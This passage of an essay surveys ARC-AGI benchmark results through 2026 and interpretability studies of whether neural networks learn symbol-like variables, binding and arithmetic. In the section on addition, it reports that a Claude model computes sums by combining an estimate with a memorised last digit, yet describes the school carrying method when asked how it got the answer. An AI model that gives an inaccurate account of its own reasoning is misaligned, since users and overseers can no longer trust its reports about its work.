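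Chollet's preferred method did not do well in the 2025 contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry, NVARC, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per puzzle. NVIDIA, whose researchers built it, attributes the result to synthetic data, training during the test and careful engineering. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, Barbadillo (2025) describes a program search that was guided by a neural network and kept learning as it went. This was close to what Chollet had recommended, but it solved none of the private puzzles. Trelis reports a score of 1.67% after three months of work on models that wrote Python. These failures show that the idea was hard to put into practice with the contest's limited computing power.

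NVARC's success also exposed a weakness in the test. Chollet had written in 2019 that an ideal benchmark would be impossible to practise for, and he had tried to choose puzzles that people could not easily generate in bulk. But NVARC's builders trained it on synthetic puzzles, and some of its skill came from that practice.

Outside the contest, where people could use the best commercial models, searching over text worked about as well as searching over programs. Jeremy Berman had reached 53.6% on the original ARC in 2024 by having a model write and improve Python programs. He then replaced the Python with English instructions, as he explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. Grok 4 wrote 30 sets of instructions for each puzzle. If none worked on all the examples, it revised the best five separately and then wrote five new sets that drew on all five. This scored 79.6% on the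 original ARC and cost $8.42 per puzzle.

Berman had also switched to a better model, so the improvement doesn't show that English is better than Python. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* allows a closer comparison, because Eric Pang also used Grok 4 but had it write Python programs. On ARC-AGI-2, Berman scored 29.4% with English for $3,648 in total, and Pang scored 26.0% with Python for $476, about an eighth as much.

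Running code also helped cheaper models considerably. In Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), a system repeatedly wrote, tested and improved programs. It raised the score of Kimi K2.5, a model with openly available weights, from 12.1% to 34.0%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4%. Each model was the same with and without the system, but the system also made many more attempts, so the programs may not account for the whole gain.

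Ordinary reasoning models caught up within months. These are some of the main results on ARC-AGI-2, again from different sets of puzzles:

| System | What it searched or adjusted | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC (2025) | A network's weights | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Pang with Grok 4 (2025) | Python programs | 26.0% | about $4 |
| Berman with Grok 4 (2025) | English instructions | 29.4% | about $30 |
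| Imbue with Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | Programs | 95% | $8.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Text | 89.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Text | 95.8% | – |

The last two scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also reports that GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the original puzzles. In these tests the model receives the grids as text and has to write the answer without an interpreter that could run code to test its ideas.

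This makes it hard to accept the conclusion of *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a March 2026 survey. It argues from the results of hybrids that representations built from reusable parts, together with learning to learn, are "necessary for high performance". A reasoning model may contain such representations, but nobody had to add a program search to produce them.

Hybrids are still very competitive when computing power is limited. The 2026 contest, whose results came out on 4 December, required entries to run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", without separating their effects. Another leading entry was clearly a hybrid. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026)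 describes language-model agents that write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent that inspects and revises their answers. This entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

### AlexNot, a solver without a neural network

In 2026, Nicky Case and Nora Danger built AlexNot, a purely symbolic solver, to see how far a system could get without deep learning. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* explains that AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the examples, meaning one that is short and leaves few errors to correct. In the puzzle above, a program that listed every output cell would make no errors, but it would be longer than "keep the largest object, then mirror" and would be useless on the test grid.

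AlexNot makes changes to its better programs and keeps the improvements, rather than trying every combination. It uses hand-written pattern matchers based on core knowledge to help choose which changes to try. People can read every step of the resulting program.

The program scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. That is impressive for a program that runs for 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, because ARC Prize had removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Case and Danger compare the score to the top three of 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. But those scores were on private puzzles, and the program solved only 16 of the 120 public ones, so solving a few more or fewer would change the ranking.

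They then combined AlexNot with NVARC, and the pair scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.03% on the private 2025 puzzles and 27.64% on the leaderboard that contestants could see. Adding AlexNot therefore raised the score by about 4 to 7.5 points, depending on which NVARC score is the right comparison.

For two solvers A and B, the share of puzzles that at least one of them solves is:

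share solved by A + share solved by B − share solved by both

Suppose NVARC solves 28 puzzles out of 100 and AlexNot solves 13, including 9 that NVARC also solves. Together they solve 28 + 13 − 9 = 32. ARC contests allow two answers per puzzle, so a combined system can submit one from each solver. Compared with submitting two answers from NVARC, it gains a point when only AlexNot's answer is right and loses one when only NVARC's second answer is right.

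A gain therefore shows that AlexNot solved some puzzles NVARC missed. Case and Danger conclude that "neural + symbolic is better than either alone", which is true of these two solvers. But the puzzles AlexNot added may not need symbols, because almost any two solvers that make different mistakes do better together. Symbolic programs can also gain from being combined with each other. Nearly all the entries to the 2020 contest were hand-written program searches, and when ARC Prize pooled the entries, they solved 49% of the puzzles, more than twice as many as the winner.

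A better test would replace AlexNot with a second neural solver that is equally accurate alone. If AlexNot still added more than that solver, it would be contributing something that an equally accurate network did not. Even this would show only that symbols were useful at that level of performance. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, later reached 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard, and that the large reasoning models scored far higher.

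The strongest argument for AlexNot is its efficiency, which was Chollet's original subject. It needed neither millions of practice puzzles nor a network trained on the internet. However, its builders added core knowledge by hand, and Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes built-in knowledge into account. AlexNot's low cost alone therefore doesn't show that it is more intelligent than NVARC.

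### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the static grids with small games. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

That gap lasted less than six months. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The official results list 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

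The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that preserved only the notes the model selected, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes had already tripled GPT-5.6's score. The harness is a symbolic program, so its contribution counts if the prediction is read as being about the whole system. But these two settings only help the model remember what it has done. They don't contain any rules about the games or search for a solution.

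Some other successful systems did run code. One of them, Tycho, can have a program built that simulates a game, test the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. ARC Prize lists Tycho at 100% in July, before any model had come close in the official tests, but this score was on public games that its builders could study. Even the smaller open-source entries could succeed without running programs. ARC Prize reported that, of the three that won prizes midway through the 2026 contest, one wrote and ran Python and the other two only chose actions.

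GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, but Astra used fewer than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. By this measure, it acquired skill more efficiently than people. However, the measure counts only actions taken during the game, so it leaves out everything the model learned in training. It also leaves out cost, which was about $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9%. ARC Prize described the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but not as AGI, in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication.

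The post also describes Astra's note-taking, which is closer to Chollet's original prediction than a high score is. While playing, Astra invented a shorthand for each game. It recorded the player's position as `P=(24,20)` and wrote plans such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2`, which meant changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize called these notes a "compact symbolic world model", and they do tie names to values and apply the same operation to different objects. Nobody had given Astra the notation, and no interpreter ran it, so the network had to read its own notes and work out what followed from them.

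## Do trained networks form symbols of their own?

Anyone could read the shorthand that GPT-6 Astra invented for the ARC games. A network might also handle symbols internally, in the numbers its units compute between reading one word and writing the next. Researchers have begun to look for symbols there, and their findings bear on a 2022 argument about whether a network can learn symbols or people have to build them in.

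### The exchange in Noema

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun argued that the dispute came down to whether symbol manipulation has to be hard-coded or can be learned. They agreed that human-like AI would need symbol manipulation, but thought a network could learn it from examples, as people do. In their view, symbols began as inventions for working together, like maps and rituals, and people learned to do sums in their heads by first doing them on paper.

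Browning and LeCun also thought that symbolic reasoning could come in degrees. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. They considered this a problem that deep learning could overcome, and said that Marcus saw it as one that deep learning could not. They argued that a hand-written symbol module would only make things worse, because it would be a bottleneck for all reasoning.

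Marcus answered that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He wrote that how a system came to manipulate symbols is a separate question from how it works afterwards. He still thought it more likely that something close to symbols had to be there from the start. He pointed out that a baby ibex can climb down a mountainside soon after birth, and asked why a new network shouldn't start with a little symbol manipulation. He also asked why LeCun, whose own plan for human-like AI had six built-in modules, objected to building in symbols.

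Marcus then sorted systems into three kinds:

1. Systems with symbol manipulation built in, such as programming languages.
2. Systems that start without it but can learn it, given the right data and training.
3. Systems that cannot acquire all of it, even with adequate training.

He put the networks of 2022 in the third group, "with some caveats", while Browning and LeCun in effect put them in the second. This disagreement can be tested by training a network of a 2022 design and looking for working variables inside it. If it has them, it belongs at least partly in the second group. Not finding any would be less conclusive, because better training data might still produce them.

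### How a language model completes a pattern

The most detailed account of such a variable comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Meta's Llama 3 70B two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third, using randomly chosen words. A prompt might look like this:

```
cup  sky   cup
red  dog   red
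fish lamp  ?
```

The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "fish". The other version of the task used the pattern ABB, as in "la ta ta" from Marcus's experiment with infants. Because the words are random, the model cannot rely on which words usually go together. It got 95% of the problems right.

A transformer performs many attention calculations side by side in each layer. Each of these is called an attention head and has its own weights. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that solve the puzzle in order:

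1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" work on the last word of each complete example. At the second "cup", they look for the same word earlier in the line and find it in first place. They pass on mainly the place, not the word, so the result for the second "red" is very similar. It works like the variable A.
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" work at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last place in each complete example, find A both times, and predict that A comes next.
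3. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word in A's place in the unfinished line and copy it, which gives "fish".

If the pattern were ABB, the first group would find the match in the second position, and the last group would retrieve "lamp". Programmers call the last step dereferencing, which means using a variable's name to get its current value.

To check this account, the researchers used a method called patching. They wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word played different parts, such as "cup sky cup" and "sky cup cup". Both lines end in "cup", but it is A in the first and B in the second. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt and replaced a head's output at that word with its output from the second. If the head carried only the word, nothing should change. If it carried the variable, the model should start to favour "lamp". They measured the effect as:

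effect = (lamp − fish, after patching) − (lamp − fish, before patching)

Each word here stands for the score the model gives it as the next word. In a made-up example, if "fish" led by 5 points before patching and trailed by 3 afterwards, the effect would be 3 − (−5) = 8. Only a small share of the heads had a large effect, and those heads were in the expected layers.

Yang and colleagues also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to cause the same drop. At least in this model, the symbol-like heads were necessary for the task.

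The patching tests used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. They show how the mechanism works when it succeeds, but provide very little evidence about the 5% of problems the model got wrong. The first two groups of heads also kept some trace of the particular word, so their variables were not perfectly abstract.

### Keeping track of who has what

Understanding ordinary text also requires binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to connect him with Thailand, not France.

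They found that the model adds the same kind of tag to both members of a pair. The tag is a list of numbers, and it does not depend on which names or countries are in the passage. To find Bob's country, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters by exchanging the tags while leaving the words alone:

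| Tags exchanged | Right about the first person | Right about the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because two exchanges cancel out, as they should if the model compares tags. Random changes to the activity made hardly any difference. The researchers found such tags in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, although one kind of question used a different mechanism.

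Later studies described the tags as a kind of numbering. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it a common finding that models match the second entity with the second attribute, whatever they are. This works well for short lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists of 20 groups, each like "Ann loves pie". The numbering was precise at both ends of the list but imprecise in the middle, where it accounted for only about 20% of what the model did. Many of the other predictions pointed to nearby groups.

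The models make up for this with two other mechanisms. One uses the word in the question, such as "pie", to find what the model stored with it. The other points directly to the answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined these two with numbering in a formula, it matched one model's probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1. Numbering alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely. A database looks up the tenth entry as exactly as the first, so it doesn't need the extra mechanisms.

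The evidence is less certain for variables in program code. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports that all mentions of a variable fall in the same small region of a model's activity, even when the surrounding code is random. But the researchers had first selected the 30 dimensions that best predicted which variable was mentioned, so some clustering was to be expected. The result shows that the model's activity contains this information, but only an intervention like Feng and Steinhardt's could show that the model uses it.

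### Adding without carrying

Schoolchildren learn an exact symbolic method for arithmetic, and language models seem to have found other methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One set of steps estimates the sum at about 92. At the same time, another uses only the last digits, applying what amounts to a memorised rule that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, however, Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

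Two imprecise paths can therefore give an exact result, but unlike the school method, they do so only if the rough estimate is close enough. The answer will still be right if the estimate is off by up to 4 in either direction, but if it is off by 6, the model will miss by exactly 10.

Other researchers found something closer to a general rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral like a coiled spring. The company Goodfire describes an addition module that places numbers on several circles. A circle with a period of 10 is like a clock face with ten hours, so 4, 14 and 24 all share one position. To add 6 and 8, the module solves a small problem on each circle:

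- On the circle of 2, 0 + 0 = 0.
- On the circle of 5, 1 + 3 = 4.
- On the circle of 10, 6 + 8 = 14, which is at position 4.

The numbers 4, 14 and 24 share the same position on each of these three circles, so a network also needs circles with longer periods or a rough estimate of size. But on any one circle, the same operation works for every pair of numbers. This is more like an operation over variables than a memorised table is, though it is nothing like the column method Marcus had in mind.

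### Replacing a network's activity with a formula

All these studies looked for a particular mechanism. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, instead asked whether a symbolic formula could stand in for a large part of a model's internal activity. One of them was Smolensky, who had designed his 1990 method of binding roles to fillers for networks that people would build. The new study tested whether ordinary networks had learned it themselves. The formula is:

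*E* = *W*(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ is the list for a filler, such as "poet", and *r*ᵢ is the list for its role, such as "object of the sentence". The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. *W* and *b* stretch and shift the total to fit the network's activity, and *E* is the resulting prediction.

The researchers fitted this formula to GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with openly available weights. They used six tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles, short Python programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. At every layer, they replaced the model's activity for the task's input with the formula's predictions, then let the model write its answer. On every task, its average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original. Such a close fit was not guaranteed, since in small networks trained to rearrange letters, a version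 of the formula that ignored the order of the letters did poorly.

The researchers also used the formula to make precise edits. To move "clever" from the poet to the spy in "The spy helped the clever poet", they subtracted the numbers for "clever" in its old role and added those for its new one. The model then answered as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". In −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8 in the same way, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as expected 90.3% of the time on average.

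McCoy and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that the network's symbols are only approximate. This is plausible, but some failures could come from errors in the formula. Another of their tests provides better evidence. They used a separate network to reconstruct complicated sentences from a model's activity at the final full stop. It got 71% of sentences exactly right from GPT-OSS's real activity and 96% from the formula's version, although it had been trained only on real activity. The formula seems to have removed noise from a structure that was already there.

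The researchers chose the possible roles themselves, which makes the method hard to apply to open-ended text. They also don't claim that the network performs these multiplications. The formula describes the structure of its activity but not how the network produces it.

### Variables and shortcuts

A true variable accepts any value, and operations treat every value alike. A shortcut can give the same answers on familiar cases and fail on rare ones, so ordinary test scores may not distinguish a shortcut from a true variable. Li and Webb (2026) designed a test to tell them apart in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. In some of the training data, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then recognise ABB from a B-word in third place, without comparing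 words. For the test, they swapped the two groups of words, which should make a network fail if it relies on the shortcut but not if it compares words.

Networks trained on such data with a vocabulary of 100 words did fail, although they had been nearly perfect on familiar cases. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed. Li and Webb also looked inside. They calculated the average difference in activity between A and B at the third word, used it to turn one into the other, and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. More varied training data greatly increased this "flip rate":

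| What varied in the training data | Least varied | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| Different examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Words in the vocabulary | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Words restricted to one role | All: about 0% | None: 98% |

The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that might help with symbols, such as the separate lists for queries, keys and values, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. A plain network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to train.

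The new network had far more varied data than the plain network in Marcus's 1998 example, which never learned to copy the last digit. The new network also used the same list of numbers for a word wherever the word appeared, so some sharing between positions was still built in. These differences may explain why the two results appear to contradict each other.

The experiment also has a limited scope. Its networks developed only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama, and they applied the rule to new words differently than Llama does. The two patterns are much simpler than any task people want AI to do.

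Even a network with well-organised internal symbols can fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that training may organise only the combinations it includes. In that case the network would have something like a variable for familiar values, but new values would not automatically fit into it. Marcus had worried about this since the 1990s.

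### "Whither symbols"

People have long taken three abilities as evidence that human thought is symbolic: combining familiar parts, producing an unlimited variety of new sentences, and learning from few examples. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that these abilities are no longer good evidence, because neural networks now show all three to a similar degree when judged by the standards applied to people. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote, for instance, had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data.

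Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. They distinguish the problem a mind solves from the process it uses, much as aerodynamics explains why birds can fly while feathers and muscles explain how they do it. Grammar and logic may describe the problem well even if the brain only approximates them. They acknowledge that networks acquired these abilities by training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. The networks also needed trillions of words, whereas people need an estimated 10 to 100 million.

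McCoy, one of the five authors, has since put more emphasis on symbols inside the network, writing with colleagues in 2026 that symbols matter in a network's internal processing as well as in its training data. McCoy and his colleagues place themselves between Fodor and Pylyshyn, who expected a capable network to implement a symbol system, and those who hoped to eliminate symbols. On this view, which Smolensky has called "limitivism", a network approaches a symbol system without quite becoming one. The two papers are compatible, since Griffiths and colleagues had left open how networks produce their behaviour.

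*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay, argues instead that symbol manipulation is not an innate part of human thought but a skill that people learn with effort, use mostly on paper, and internalise only approximately. The writer once taught volunteers basic group theory, a branch of algebra, and found that they did little better than chance when asked about the general rules. Professional mathematicians make mistakes too. The essay concludes that AI's success in mathematics does not vindicate symbolic theories of the mind, because proof assistants and equations are tools that an intelligent system uses, not the source of its intelligence.

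This explains why people find formal mathematics hard, but not how Marcus's seven-month-olds, who could not write, picked up a pattern like ABB after about two minutes of listening. Li and Webb's networks learned the same kind of pattern without built-in symbols, but only after tens of thousands of examples. The comparison is not exact, because the infants also had seven months of other experience. Even so, the speed of human learning is now a better argument for built-in structure than the claim that networks cannot learn variables.

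### Two readings of the same evidence

On the strict reading, which requires hand-built symbolic machinery, these studies count against the prediction. Nobody gave Llama a variable called A or told GPT-OSS how to represent the object of a sentence. Attention may have helped, since it already compares words and fetches values, but Li and Webb's plain network formed a similar variable without it. Their transformer had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, from 2019, so for simple patterns, a type of network that existed well before Marcus's essay belongs in his second group, the systems that can learn symbols. The studies don't show that any network has acquired the full machinery or that it works reliably, and Marcus defined his third group by both.

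The functional reading, which accepts symbols that a network has learned, is better supported. Marcus's 2020 test compares a network's parts with variables, bindings and operations, and so far the match is partial. Llama's attention heads assign variables and fetch their values, but Claude adds numbers by combining an estimate with a memorised last digit.

It is also uncertain whether networks need such symbols to succeed. Some of Li and Webb's networks reached 95% accuracy on familiar cases before the researchers could detect any symbols in them, and developed them only after much more training. A network can evidently do well without variables when the test resembles its training. Marcus's narrower claim, that a system needs variables to be robust, could still be true, but nobody has yet shown this for a model that handles open-ended problems.
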